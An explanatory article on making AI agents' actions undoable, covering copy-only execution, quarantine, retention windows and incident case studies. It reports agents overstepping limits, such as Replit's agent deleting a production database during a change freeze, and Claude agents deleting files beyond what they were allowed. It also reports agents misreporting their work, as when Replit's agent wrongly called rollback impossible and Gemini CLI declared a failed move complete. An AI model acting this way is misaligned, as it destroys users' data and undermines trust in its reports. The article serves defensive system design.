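# Reversible and quarantine-based containment of AI-driven actions: copying, staging and preserved history

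## What makes an automated action reversible

Reversible containment means running AI systems so that people can undo a mistaken action. It is one of several ways to limit the damage automated software can do, along with access permissions, human approval and sandboxes, which restrict the files, networks and services a program can reach. Most of its methods are old and simple. The software may work on a copy, move a file to a holding area when asked to delete it, or hold outgoing messages until someone has checked the whole job. But AI systems now make the changes themselves, faster than anyone can review each one.

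In this field, an agent is an AI system that carries out a task by choosing and making a series of tool calls. A tool call is a single request to a program or service, such as a request to edit a file, run a query or send an email. A side effect is any change the call leaves outside the agent's own memory.

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to tidy her team's shared folder and email everyone a summary. The agent lists the contents, which changes nothing. It then creates three subfolders, moves forty files into them, deletes six that look like duplicates, overwrites an out-of-date index and sends the email. The next morning a colleague finds that two of the deleted files were his revised drafts. The manager can remove the subfolders, and she can move the files back if there is a record of where each one came from. She can recover the drafts only if a copy exists somewhere. She can't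 take back the email, which has reached eight inboxes, so the best she can do is send a second one to correct it.

### Restoration and compensation

Moving the files back is restoration, which returns the affected state to exactly what it was before the action. The second email is a further action that offsets the first without erasing it, which is called compensation.

Database researchers have distinguished between undoing an action and compensating for it for decades. In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) gave the example of an underpaid employee. Once the payment has gone through, the remedy is to pay the missing sum, and the records then show both payments. He noted that accountants had always corrected errors this way, by adding a new entry rather than altering the books. He also described "real" actions that nothing can undo, such as a cash dispenser paying out money. In an interview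 with the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, he gave the examples of drilling a hole in a piece of metal and handing someone a dollar bill. He could ask for the dollar back, but asking is another action, and the other person might refuse.

Compensation usually leaves some effects of the original action in place. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) gives the example of a customer who returns goods to a shop. The shop may give a full refund or only store credit. The sale may also have triggered an order to the supplier for fresh stock and put the customer on a mailing list, and whoever designs the compensation has to decide what happens to each. Compensation guarantees only a consistent state, which may differ from the one the shop would have reached without the sale. To judge a particular compensation, Korth and colleagues compare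 the result with an imaginary history in which every dependent transaction ran but the cancelled one did not. For the shared folder, that history would include whatever the manager's colleagues did with their files in the meantime.

Compensation can be hard to distinguish from exact restoration. In *Can You Undo It?*, a preprint on undoing agents' actions, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) used one tool call to create a table in a small SQLite database and then deleted the table. With an ordinary table, the database's contents returned to their starting point. With a table that numbers its rows automatically, SQLite kept an empty internal bookkeeping table that had not been there before. Few people would mind an extra empty table, but it means that deleting the created table was compensation in that case, not exact restoration.

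### Three requirements for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration:

1. Something recorded the prior state in full, either in an accessible version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. The actor already has the authority to write that state back, without another person stepping in.
3. No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

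The overwritten index cannot be restored because nobody kept a record of the old text, even though the agent has the right to edit the file and nobody has opened it since. Restoring the index in full would require a copy of the text as it stood just before the overwrite. A copy from Monday morning, for example, would be missing whatever people added that afternoon.

An agent may also lack the authority to undo its own action. Suppose the agent removes a colleague's access to the folder. An audit log, the running record of who did what, shows exactly which rights she had. But the agent's account can remove members and not add them, so only the folder's owner can restore her access, and the owner is on holiday. Waghmare and Sufi point out that an audit log may meet the requirement for a record without meeting the other two.

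For the last requirement, suppose the agent makes a salary spreadsheet public for ten minutes, and a stranger downloads it in that time. The file is intact and its original setting is restored, but no backup can undo the download.

The boundary of this third requirement is hard to draw. For example, moving a file in a shared folder may automatically notify everyone who follows it, and it is unclear whether that counts as an outsider seeing the change. The specification that Waghmare and Sufi tested treats the intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. If a change only triggers a notification, the specification rates it by whether the change itself can be undone. They concede that a reviewer who counts every notification may reach a stricter rating. Their convention seems reasonable for ordinary office files but bad for a folder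 where a file's name alone reveals confidential information.

An undo that meets all three requirements can still be unsafe. If a person or program changes the same file between the agent's action and the undo, restoring the old version erases those changes.

### The same action in different surroundings

The three requirements concern the action and its circumstances, including which copies exist, what rights the account has and who was watching, rather than what the agent intended.

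Waghmare and Sufi show how much reversibility can vary for a single command, "close tab". They entered drafts in a test web page, closed the tab and tried to recover the text. When the draft was unsaved in a plain text box, reopening the closed tab returned the exact text in Chromium and Firefox but an empty box in Safari. An unsaved draft in a rich-text editor came back empty in all three browsers. When the page saved the text to local storage on every input, the whole draft returned in all three, even when the researchers opened the address afresh. The test was small, with two invented drafts per condition, each repeated once, and the researchers drove the browsers by different methods. The results are therefore not enough to judge Safari, but they do support the narrower point that one cannot tell from a tool's name alone whether its action is reversible.

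An agent's own account of whether an action can be reversed is no more reliable. Vanlightly's *Remediation* compares two accidents from July 2025. In one, an agent from the software company Replit deleted the production database of a user, Jason Lemkin, during a freeze on all changes, then told him a rollback was impossible. He tried the rollback anyway and recovered his data. In the other, a user asked Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that works through typed commands, to move his files into a new subfolder. The command to create the subfolder failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had worked, and the moves that followed destroyed the files one by one. When the user asked the agent to undo the change, it looked for the files in the subfolder, which had never existed.

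One agent reported a recoverable loss as permanent, and the other tried to recover data when it had nothing to recover from. Vanlightly concludes that recovery may have to depend on systems outside the agent, because the confusion that caused the damage also undermines the repair. That seems right, since whatever the agent intends, a file can be restored only if a copy was kept, and the agent cannot destroy a copy it cannot reach.

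Reversibility also differs from severity. Suppose an agent pays a large invoice twice and the supplier refunds the second payment nine days later. The refund restores the money, but wages fell due on day three, when the account was empty. Waghmare and Sufi warn that an action open to compensation can still do serious harm before the compensation arrives, and that a refund does not show that the action's consequences stay within bounds. They deliberately leave severity out of their five proposed reversibility classes. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of irreversible but minor harm, a pizza delivered to the wrong address. Nobody can undo the delivery, but a user may well accept that risk while refusing to give the same agent access to a bank account.

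### When a system can step in

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that groups an agent's actions into transactions, sorts existing defences by when they decide whether to let an effect stand. The five points it identifies are before the agent plans, when it issues a tool call, while the call runs, just before results leave the system, and after the effect. An early check can prevent damage but has little evidence to go on, while a late one can examine what happened but may come too late to help.

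Before an action takes effect, software can refuse the call or replace it with a milder one. Under copy-only execution, the automated process may write new copies but may not move, overwrite or delete originals. Under quarantine, when the agent asks to delete a file, the software moves it to a holding place where it stays intact but out of use for a set time, called the retention window. At this stage, a program can also do a dry run, reporting what it would change without changing it, and software can take a snapshot, a saved record of a whole state at one moment.

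A staging area gives the agent a separate working copy while the task runs. The agent makes its changes there, and someone then either commits them, which applies them to the original, or aborts, which discards them. An outbox does the same for outside effects, such as emails, by queuing them until commit. With both in place, the office manager would have seen forty moves, six deletions and one unsent email as a single batch, which is easier to judge than one call at a time. A single deleted draft looks like tidying, but seeing two from the same colleague together might have made her check more closely.

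After the action, people can restore from a snapshot, from quarantine or from an older version, and can compensate for any effects that weren't contained. They can see what to restore in an append-only log, where entries can be added but never changed or removed. Nearly all of these remedies depend on preparation at an earlier stage. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, if an action counts as restorable only because of a saved copy, the software must confirm the copy before the call, and the action loses that rating if the copying fails. In their file tests, the system withheld the edit whenever it could not make the copy.

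### Where the idea comes from

The first business computers kept their history partly by accident. According to Gray, each run read the old master tape and the day's activity and wrote a new tape, because that was easier than rewriting the old one. Disks let programs change data in place, and most did so for speed, losing the old value each time. Recovery logs preserve the old and new value of every change, so the database can undo an unfinished transaction. A transaction is a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. No log can undo a "real" action, so the database had to postpone those until the transaction committed. Programmers got version control, which keeps successive versions of a file, from Bell Labs in the early 1970s, and Git followed in 2005. Office users got the wastebasket on Apple's Lisa in 1983, although early Macintoshes lost the contents of the Trash at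 every restart, and Microsoft added the Recycle Bin to Windows in 1995. Files deleted by typed command skip that bin and are gone at once, which is a risk now that many agents work by typing commands.

In April 2024 Patil and colleagues proposed combining these parts for applications built on language models. They argued that checking a model's code before it runs is hard, and that people would often do better to look at the outcome and undo it if it is wrong. Their runtime, GoEX, executes the model's actions and offers two kinds of undo. In "reversal", the model writes an inverse for each action. For a database, GoEX tests the action and its inverse on a minimal imitation, because copying the real database would take too many resources. In "versioning", GoEX holds the database transaction open until the user commits or rolls back, and it uses Git for files. Versioning guarantees that an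 action can be undone, but it reduces speed or uses more disk space. Reversal lets other users keep working, but an inverse written by a model may have side effects, and the 2024 paper does not measure how often such inverses succeed. For actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, GoEX limits the possible damage in advance by releasing only the credentials that the task needs. It identifies the service with a crude text search of the user's request. Chen and colleagues have since made outside effects wait until the whole task passes a check. For deleting emails, Patil and colleagues suggested saving a local copy of the message first, because a service like Gmail may give an outside program no dependable way to reverse the deletion.

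## Copying files instead of moving or overwriting them

Copy-only execution keeps every original file in place throughout a job, so most mistakes waste disk space and require some tidying up but don't destroy data. It applies to the whole job the same precaution as saving a local copy of an email before deleting it.

If the office manager's agent had reorganised her folder this way, the job would have run as follows:

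1. The program lists the source files, with the full path and size of each.
2. It chooses a destination path for every file and confirms that the destination folders exist.
3. It refuses any destination name that another file already has, including a file from the same job.
4. It copies the files.
5. It reads each copy back and compares its checksum with the original's. A checksum is a short string computed from a file's contents. With a modern method such as SHA-256, two files with different contents practically never have the same one.
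6. It writes a manifest, a list that links each copy to its original by path and includes the checksum and the time.
7. It stops. A person, or a separate program with its own credentials, later decides whether to remove the originals.

If a program tries to avoid overwriting a file by checking that the name is free and then writing, another program can take the name in between. Operating systems therefore offer an option that, in a single operation, checks the name and creates the file only if the name is free. Some copy commands have a "don't overwrite" setting that skips a file if its name is taken but still reports success, so the program has to count the files it actually copied.

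Keeping removal as a separate step depends on permissions, since an agent can ignore an instruction. On Unix-like systems, the permissions of the folder holding a file control whether it can be deleted or renamed, so marking the file read-only prevents neither. It is safer to give the agent's account no write access to the source folder.

### What a move does

A move can destroy data even when nobody has asked for a deletion. When a file moves within one filesystem (the structure that keeps track of the files on a disk or part of a disk), the data stays where it is and the system only changes the entry that gives the file's name and folder. But a move between filesystems, such as from a laptop to a USB stick, copies the file and then deletes the original.

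Move commands differ in how they handle a new name that is already in use. The Unix command `mv` normally replaces the existing file without a prompt. The Windows `move` command prompts for confirmation when a person types it, but not when it runs from a batch file. In PowerShell, a newer Windows command language, the move command normally stops with an error. An instruction that is harmless in one of these settings can therefore erase a file in another.

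Suppose an agent has to gather 5,000 photographs of 4 MB each, 20 GB in all, from several folders into one new folder on the same disk. Cameras restart their numbering, so 300 pairs of different photographs share a name such as IMG_0412.jpg.

| Method | Photographs lost | Disk space in use afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Move with overwrite | 300 | 18.8 GB |
| Copy-only, refusing shared names | 0 | 38.8 GB |
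| Copy-only, renaming the second of each pair | 0 | 40 GB |

Moves that overwrite replace the first photograph in each same-named pair with the second, leaving a folder of 4,700 files that all look fine. Copy-only execution needs about 20 GB of extra storage until someone removes the originals. If the program refused to overwrite files with the same name, 300 photographs still exist only in their old folders, and deleting those folders would lose them. The removal step should therefore remove an original only if the manifest lists a verified copy of it.

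### The Gemini CLI loss

The Gemini CLI accident of July 2025 was a similar series of overwrites. The user, Anuraag Gupta, was a product manager trying out the agent. According to Slashdot, he wanted to move his earlier coding experiments into a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project". The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the loss to 21 July and links to Gupta's own account, which he filed as bug report 4586 with a log of the session. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) relays his analysis, which runs roughly like this:

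1. Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder they were working in and to move its contents into a new subfolder. The agent correctly replied that it could not rename a folder it was inside, and proposed creating the new folder first and then moving the files.
2. It ran `mkdir`, the command that creates a folder. The command failed, but the agent continued as if it had succeeded.
3. It moved the first file to the missing folder. When a destination does not exist, the Windows `move` command treats it as a new name for the file, so the file took the name intended for the folder.
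4. It moved the second file to the same destination. A file with that name now existed, and the second file replaced it. The third replaced the second, and so on until only the last file was left.

Vanlightly, who read the transcript, adds that the agent then listed the source folder, found it empty and declared this stage complete. But the source folder would have been empty whether or not the move had worked, so the agent needed to list the destination instead.

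People make the same mistake. In *From being moved to being renamed* (2025), a Windows 11 forum thread, a user tried to move a document from his Pictures folder to his desktop and typed only "desktop" as the destination. Windows reported "1 file(s) moved", but the document seemed to disappear because it had a new name. Nothing overwrote it, since he had moved only one document.

Accounts of the Gemini case disagree on some points. *Nine AI coding agent incidents that ended with deleted data*, a post by Adversa AI, which sells security software for agents, blames the software around the model, which it claims misread the exit code, the number a command returns to report success or failure. The post also claims that the agent ran no check afterwards, which conflicts with the listing Vanlightly found. It also says the agent moved the files in PowerShell, where the usual move command would not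 have replaced the second file. If that is right, something else must explain the overwriting, such as an option that forced it or a call to the older Windows command.

Under copy-only execution, the job would have stopped at the second step, when the program checked for the destination folder and did not find it. If the program had skipped that check, it would have saved the first copy as a file with the folder's name. The checksum would still have matched, because the contents were right and only the location was wrong. The program would then have refused to write the second copy because a file with that name already existed. Gupta would have had all his originals and one oddly named extra file. Even if each copy had overwritten the last, the originals would have survived, because the process had no permission to delete them.

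Listing the destination is not always enough either. *CLI*, a bug report on the forum of the note-taking app Obsidian, describes a command that moved a note into a folder created a moment earlier. The command printed "Moved:" and returned a success code, but the note was missing from the app's file list and search until the user reloaded the app. A check should therefore go through whichever program people will use to open the files.

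### Rewriting is not copying

A copy command writes a file's exact bytes to another location without passing them through the model. An agent can instead have the model read the file and write the text out again, which produces a new document that resembles the original, perhaps closely.

A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reported in the support forum thread *More deleting my files* that they had asked the agent to move some files from a subfolder into its parent folder and update the links. The agent instead tried to re-create the files, left at least three of them empty, and deleted the originals. The user first wrote that the files were beyond recovery, since neither the recycle bin nor undelete software had them. Support pointed to Cursor's own checkpoints and its timeline of earlier versions. The user then called restoring the files "a non-issue" and complained instead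 that the agent kept deleting them, three times that morning alone. The loss was therefore probably recoverable, because the editor had kept copies. Support also conceded that Cursor's setting against file deletion does not always work, because the model may delete files by another route. A restriction on the account would cover every such route.

In *Cursor fails to use mv*, another user complained that the agent was again rewriting whole files instead of moving them. When told to use `mv`, the agent planned to do so, but with an option that suppresses the confirmation prompt before an overwrite. The plan was better than the Gemini sequence in one respect, because it chained the commands so that the moves would run only if the command to create the folders reported success.

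Neither report shows how often rewriting damages a file. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) comes closest to measuring this. The researchers gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields and pairs of edits that should cancel out, such as splitting an accounting ledger by category and then merging it back in date order. A perfect model would return the original every time. After ten pairs, the three best models had lost or corrupted about a quarter of the content on average, scoring from 71.5% (GPT 5.4) to 80.9% (Gemini 3.1 Pro).

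A model would return a document almost intact several times and then lose ten points or more in a single round. Such rounds accounted for about 80% of the total damage, so a spot check of the first few files is poor evidence about the rest. Models also did worse on longer documents. GPT 5.4 ended at 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and at 59.9% on documents of about 10,000. Giving four of the models tools to read and write files and run code lowered their final scores by six points on average.

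These edits were much harder than repeating a text unchanged, so the figures are not error rates for copying. They also only cover models up to early 2026. Scores in the GPT family rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in sixteen months, and newer models may well do better. But an ordinary copy command should not lose content as a document gets longer, and a checksum detects a single altered character that someone skimming the file would miss.

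A model's reconstruction is also a poor substitute for a saved original for undoing a change. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) reports a test on an agent's written instructions rather than on files. The researchers changed the instructions of an agent that handled airline tasks, then tried to restore its old behaviour. Putting back the saved instructions worked, as far as they could tell given the agent's normal variation between runs. When they hid the old text and had an optimizer (the program that proposes changes to the agent) write an undo, the match with the original behaviour was about 0.16 worse, on a measure where two runs of the unchanged agent scored between 0.95 and 0.98.

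When a tool has to change the original in place, it has to make the copy first. *CoAgent* (2026), which presents a system for coordinating several agents, explains that the write often destroys the information an undo would need. The system divides every tool into three parts. The first saves what the undo will need, the second makes the change, and the third can restore the earlier state. For a command that deletes a database, the first part saves the table structure and every row. The system deletes these saved files when the session commits, so they can't be used to undo a mistake that someone notices after that.

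### Forensic and archival practice

Investigators and archivists worked on copies long before AI agents existed. A forensic examiner connects a seized disk through a write blocker, a device that allows read commands and stops commands that would change the disk. The examiner then copies every sector to an image file, including areas that hold remnants of deleted files, uses checksums to check that the copy matches, and analyzes the image. Starting a seized computer can change hundreds of files, and a court may want to know that the evidence has not changed since the seizure. Like the lack of delete permission in copy-only execution, the write blocker works regardless of what the examiner or the software tries to do.

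Digital archives keep the files they receive and make separate versions for readers, such as a PDF of an old word-processor document. Many use BagIt, a packaging format that the Library of Congress helped develop, which stores a folder of files with a manifest of their checksums. Archivists recompute the checksums over the years to find files that have decayed or changed. A manifest of an agent's copies can serve the same purpose if the agent cannot edit it, since an agent that can rewrite both a copy and its checksum can make a damaged file pass the check.

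### How copying goes wrong

Copies take up extra disk space. With 15 GB free, the photograph job would run out of space after 3,750 pictures and might leave an incomplete copy of the next one in the new folder under its proper name. A full disk can also stop unrelated programs, such as a database that stores its records there. The program should therefore compare the total size of the files with the free space before it starts, and give each copy a temporary name until its checksum matches. Copy-on-write, which shares unchanged data between copies, can avoid most of the extra space use. If there still isn't enough room, the job has to stop, as Waghmare and Sufi's system withheld an edit when it could not save the old version. Deleting old files to make room would defeat the purpose of copying, which is to preserve them.

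Some apparent copies are links to the original file. A symbolic link is a small file that points to another file by name, and a hard link is a second name for the same data. Writing to either one changes the original. Comparing checksums does not reveal a link, because the program is comparing the original with itself and the checksums always match. To be sure that a copy is separate, the program has to either compare the identifying numbers that the filesystem gives the two files or refuse links and report them.

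Checksums also leave out metadata, such as a file's owner, its dates and who may open it. According to Hitachi's *mv command (moves files or directories)*, a manual page for the company's own version of the command, a move on Windows does not preserve group and access settings, and on Unix a user who moves someone else's file can in some circumstances become its owner. On Windows the command also renames A.txt to a.txt if the user types `a.txt` when moving it. Plain copying can lose metadata too. If the photographs all take on the date of copying, anyone who sorted them by date has lost that order, though every picture is intact. Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments recovered the original bytes but did not test metadata, so a program that needs the dates or access settings should record them in the manifest.

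Unlike a disk that an examiner has taken out of use, files in a working office can change while a program copies them. If a colleague saves a long file while the program is reading it, the copy may contain the first half of the old version and the second half of the new one. A checksum computed during the same read will match the broken copy, so the program has to read the original again afterwards and start over if it has changed. This may not be enough for a live database, whose files must be consistent with one another, so the database's own export tool is the better choice.

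Copying leaves two versions of every file, and people may edit different ones. Had the Cursor agent made true copies and left the originals alone, the project would have held two files called main.js. Any page whose link the agent had failed to update would have kept loading the old one, and a programmer could have edited the new one without affecting that page. Recomputing the checksums and comparing them with the manifest shows which of the two has changed since the copying, but if both have, someone has to merge them by hand. Deciding before the job starts which set will be current, and making the other read-only when it finishes, saves trouble.

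Copying also multiplies sensitive data. The copy of a salary spreadsheet that only two people could open may take on the looser access settings of its new folder. If the law requires the company to erase someone's data, the company also has to find every extra copy. The manifest lists the copies the job made, but not the nightly backup's later copies of them.

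## Quarantine instead of deletion

Someone eventually has to remove the originals after a copying job, and many other jobs consist only of removing files. Quarantine makes removal reversible until the retention window ends. If the office manager's agent had quarantined her colleague's two drafts, he could have gotten them back the next morning.

### States, permissions and records

A request to delete an item in use sends it to quarantine, where ordinary programs can't open it but its contents stay the same. The item can return to use from there, but if it hasn't by the end of the quarantine period, the software removes it for good. An item in use should never go straight to final removal.

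The agent only needs permission to request quarantine. The item's owner or an administrator decides whether to restore it, and a separate program, with credentials the agent doesn't have, carries out the final removal. An agent that could also empty the quarantine could still permanently delete anything it can quarantine. These permissions are easy to get wrong on Unix-like systems, because moving a file out of a folder takes the same permission as deleting it. The agent should therefore send its request to a separate service, which moves the file using its own account.

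The service has to store each item's original location and permissions, the date it was quarantined, the actor that removed it, and the reason. If the location is missing, someone has to work out where the file belonged, and if the permissions are missing, a restored salary spreadsheet may be readable by the whole office. The retention window starts on the quarantine date. A reviewer can use the actor and the reason to find everything that one faulty job removed. Each item also needs a unique label, since two quarantined files may both be called notes.txt. If a newer file occupies the original location when an item is restored, the service should restore the old file under a different name.

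The Windows Recycle Bin stores each deleted file's contents in one file and its original path, size and deletion time in another. Neither records which program deleted the file or why, but this mattered little when a person had just pressed the Delete key.

### Existing forms of quarantine

The table compares four common forms with the project quarantine at the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which programmers install shared Python code.

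| System | Who puts items in | Who can restore them | What ends the quarantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop recycle bin | The user | The user | The user empties it, or it reaches a size or time limit |
| Soft deletion in a database | The application | The application's staff, or users if it offers an undo | A clean-up job, if there is one |
| Antivirus quarantine | The antivirus program | Usually an administrator | A time limit or an administrator |
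| Email quarantine | The mail filter | Often the recipient for suspected spam, usually an administrator for suspected malware | A time limit |
| PyPI project quarantine | An administrator or an automatic rule | An administrator | An administrator releases or deletes the project |

Soft deletion leaves a record where it is and marks it as deleted, usually by filling in a date. Every query then has to skip the marked records, and a programmer who forgets this in one mailing job will send letters to former customers. Marked records can also block new ones. If the database allows only one account per email address, a customer who closed her account may be unable to open another.

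An antivirus program moves a suspicious file to a protected folder and often scrambles the file's contents so that nobody can run it by accident. An email quarantine holds suspicious incoming messages before they reach the inbox, much as an outbox holds outgoing ones.

### PyPI's figures

PyPI has published an unusual amount about how its quarantine works. According to PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024), administrators who received a malware report used to have one main remedy, deleting the whole project. PyPI's help page, *Common questions*, describes deletion as irreversible "without exception", though according to a footnote in the 2024 post, staff can slowly rebuild some of the records after a catastrophe. Hopper (2026), in *PyPI Moved 1.92 Exabytes Last Year. Its Safety Team Is One Person*, reports that about 36 terabytes from deleted releases and abandoned uploads sit in cold storage,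 as much as all the live files. The contents of many deleted packages therefore probably still exist, but PyPI has no routine way to restore them.

Since August 2024, PyPI administrators have been able to quarantine a project instead of deleting it. Installation programs can no longer find the project and its owner can't change it, but its history stays intact. By the end of that year, they had quarantined about 140 projects. They released one after its owner corrected a violation of PyPI's rule against obscuring how code works, and removed the others.

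Although only one of the 140 quarantined projects was released, quarantine was useful because it let administrators act before they were certain, often from a phone at night or on a weekend. When the feature was new, PyPI (2024) gave this as a reason for it, since administrators could protect users sooner and still restore a project after a false alarm.

Acting early matters a great deal for a popular package. In March 2026 attackers published two poisoned versions of LiteLLM, a package that programs use to call language models. These versions stole passwords and keys from the machines that installed them. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours 32 minutes, just over half of which had passed before anyone reported the problem. It counts more than 119,000 downloads of the poisoned versions. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, cites a lower count by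 Daniel Hnyk of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. The counts differ mostly because they cover different lengths of time; the rates are fairly close, at about 780 and 1,020 downloads a minute.

PyPI automatically quarantined a second poisoned package, Telnyx, after reports from people it trusts. That took 3 hours 42 minutes, and the wait between the first report and the quarantine was 45 minutes longer than for LiteLLM. One case of each is not enough to show that automation is slower. But PyPI's idea in 2024 was to require at least two reports, including one from a trusted researcher, so that ordinary users couldn't take down a project they disliked. Under such a rule, automatic quarantine has to wait for the second report, however convincing the first is.

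### How long to keep an item

The right retention window depends on how long people take to notice that an item was wrongly deleted. Let F(T) be the share of these mistakes that someone notices within T days. If people ask for the item back as soon as they notice, a window of T days saves that share of the wrongly deleted items.

Suppose the delay follows an exponential distribution with an average of m days. This means that a mistake nobody has noticed yet is equally likely to come to light on any given day, however long the item has been missing. Then

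F(T) = 1 − e^(−T/m)

With an average of 10 days, a 7-day window saves 1 − e^(−0.7), or about 50%, and a 30-day window saves 1 − e^(−3), or about 95%. Saving 99% requires a 46-day window. These figures are illustrative because the 10-day average is assumed, not measured.

The exponential form is also probably too optimistic about long windows. People miss a working draft within hours but may not look for a tax record until the following year. Suppose that nine mistakes in ten come to light after 2 days on average, and the rest after 82 days on average. The overall average is still 10 days, but the shares are different:

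| Retention window | Saved, single exponential delay | Saved, mix of short and long delays |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 50% | 88% |
| 30 days | 95% | 93% |
| 90 days | over 99.9% | 97% |

In the mixed case, a short window saves most items, but some are still lost even with a three-month window. Setting the window by file type therefore makes more sense than using one for everything. An office might quarantine drafts for a month and accounts for more than a year.

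Longer windows cost more. An office that deletes 2 GB a day has about 60 GB in a 30-day quarantine at any time. Let c be the cost of keeping an item for one day, q the chance that its deletion was a mistake, and L the loss if nobody can recover it. With the single exponential delay, the expected cost per item is

cT + qLe^(−T/m)

which is lowest when T = m ln(qL / cm), provided that qL is larger than cm. Suppose one deletion in a hundred is a mistake, each loss costs $100 and storage costs a tenth of a cent per item per day. With m still at 10 days, the best window is about 46 days. Doubling the loss to $200 adds only 7 days, so a rough guess at the value of a file is good enough. The formula leaves out the risk of a leak, which also grows with the window and may justify a shorter one for confidential files.

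### Deletions that skip quarantine

Typed commands skip the recycle bin because the bin is part of the desktop software, which moves a file there when someone drags it. The Unix command `rm` removes the file's entry from its folder and frees its space. Replacing `rm` with a command that moves files to the bin doesn't protect files the agent deletes another way, such as from a Python script.

Agents may use such commands even in products meant for people who never open a terminal. In early 2026 Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general computer work, to organize his wife's desktop. By his account, he allowed it to delete only temporary Office files, but it deleted a folder with about 15 years of family photos. Futurism quotes a screenshot in which Claude wrote that its script had run `rm -rf` on what it took to be an empty folder. That command deletes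 a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that over 15,000 photos disappeared without going to the Trash, and that standard recovery tools failed.

Apple's support staff then helped Davidov recover the photos from iCloud Drive, Apple's online file storage. The command had skipped the bin on the Mac, but iCloud Drive keeps deleted files in its own quarantine. According to Apple's *Recover deleted files on iCloud.com*, users can recover files for 30 days after deleting them on any connected device.

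Docker, a company that sells sandboxes for agents, attributes the rescue to the 30-day window still being open. But Claude reported the mistake itself, so Davidov probably knew about it quickly, and a much shorter window might have been enough. The storage location mattered more, because the photos were also on servers where a command on the Mac couldn't permanently delete them. By contrast, when an agent deleted the database of the software company PocketOS, the backups stored with it were deleted too. Apple can't restore files that a user has permanently removed, so an agent with full control of the iCloud account could have destroyed the photos there as well. The story is based on Davidov's own posts, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* describes it as an allegation.

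Recovery software is a poor substitute for quarantine. On a magnetic disk, the contents of a deleted file usually stay in place until something overwrites them. On a solid-state drive, the operating system normally sends a TRIM command listing the blocks that are free. The drive may erase them at once or later, and many drives return only zeros for those blocks from then on.

Docker blames TRIM for a data loss in December 2025 that a user described on Reddit. The user had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to clean up an old project, and it ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three names were folders in the project, but `~/` means the user's home folder, so the command also deleted their documents, settings and stored passwords.

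A similar loss occurred at the Mythic Society, a heritage organisation in Bengaluru, on 19 July 2026. The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe* recounted it that September, drawing on a bug report. Claude Code was clearing an application's cache in a Linux system running inside Windows. A mistake with quotation marks left a folder name empty, so the command became an instruction to delete everything, including files on the connected Windows drives. The deletion ran for about four minutes. Claude Code tried twice to stop it, but a safety filter blocked both attempts as interference with a running job. Udaya Kumar P L, who directs the society's digital conservation project, finally shut the system down by hand.

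The society reportedly lost about 15% of its records, including the only photographs of some sites. Recovery tools could list the file names but returned only zeros for the contents. This account is based on a first-hand bug report, but the blog is not a careful source. For example, it attributes the loss to the agent's elevated privileges, although the command it prints ran under the web server's account, which normally has few privileges.

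In another Claude Code deletion, reported in September 2026, a developer had told the agent to make repairs on copies and leave the working files alone, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. An old test copy contained 614 junctions, Windows folders that look ordinary but point to other folders, in this case the live files. When the agent cleared out the test copy, the deletion followed the junctions and removed 48,218 live files in under two minutes. It also destroyed the contents stored in the project's Git repository, so Git could still list thousands of files but not recover them. The account comes from a Reddit post that is no longer online, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes the deletion as alleged.

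If the post is accurate, quarantine would probably have prevented the loss. Moving the test copy to another folder on the same disk would have moved the junctions without touching the files they pointed to. Those files could still have been deleted at the end of the retention window if the program that emptied the quarantine followed the junctions, so that program has to remove links without following them.

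### When quarantine does the damage

Quarantining an item can do as much harm as deleting it if something else depends on it. On 21 April 2010, McAfee released an antivirus update that wrongly identified svchost.exe, an essential Windows file, as a virus. The program quarantined the file on many computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3. These computers then lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly. The quarantined file was intact, but that was little help when a computer could no longer download the corrected update, and technicians had to repair many machines one at a time. A restoration procedure therefore shouldn't depend on anything that could itself be quarantined.

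The McAfee failure was obvious within hours, but a quarantine can also cause failures that appear later. Suppose an agent tidying a server quarantines a settings file that a program reads only at startup. Nothing goes wrong until the next restart, which may come after the retention period has ended. Before quarantining an item on a live system, the software should check which programs use it. Someone should restart those programs after the quarantine, while the item is still recoverable.

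The LiteLLM quarantine also affected versions that weren't poisoned. One of the package's maintainers wrote in Hacker News' *Tell HN* that it blocked all downloads, and HackerNoon reported that no version was available. Hnyk identified 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, so the block could also stop new installations of those. PyPI had foreseen this in 2024 but considered it too rare to justify a more complicated system yet.

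The quarantine ended the same day, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), after the bad versions were "yanked", which is PyPI's form of soft deletion. PyPI explains that installers ignore a yanked release unless it is the only one that fits an exact version request. This lets people who rely on a faulty version keep installing it, but it isn't enough for malware, because anyone who requested the malicious version by number would still get it. According to PyPI's current help page, administrators can quarantine a single release and leave the others available.

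PyPI released few of those 140 projects from quarantine, but this is weak evidence about how often an AI system would quarantine the wrong thing, because human administrators chose what to quarantine. AI filters do make such mistakes. In April 2025, a machine-learning model in Microsoft's Exchange Online email service marked legitimate messages from Adobe as spam. Restoring the affected items doesn't correct the filter. Cloudsmith, which hosts software packages, warns in *Supply chain security* that a package quarantined by an automatic policy and then released by hand will go back into quarantine at the next check if it still matches the policy. To prevent this, someone has to change the policy or add an exception.

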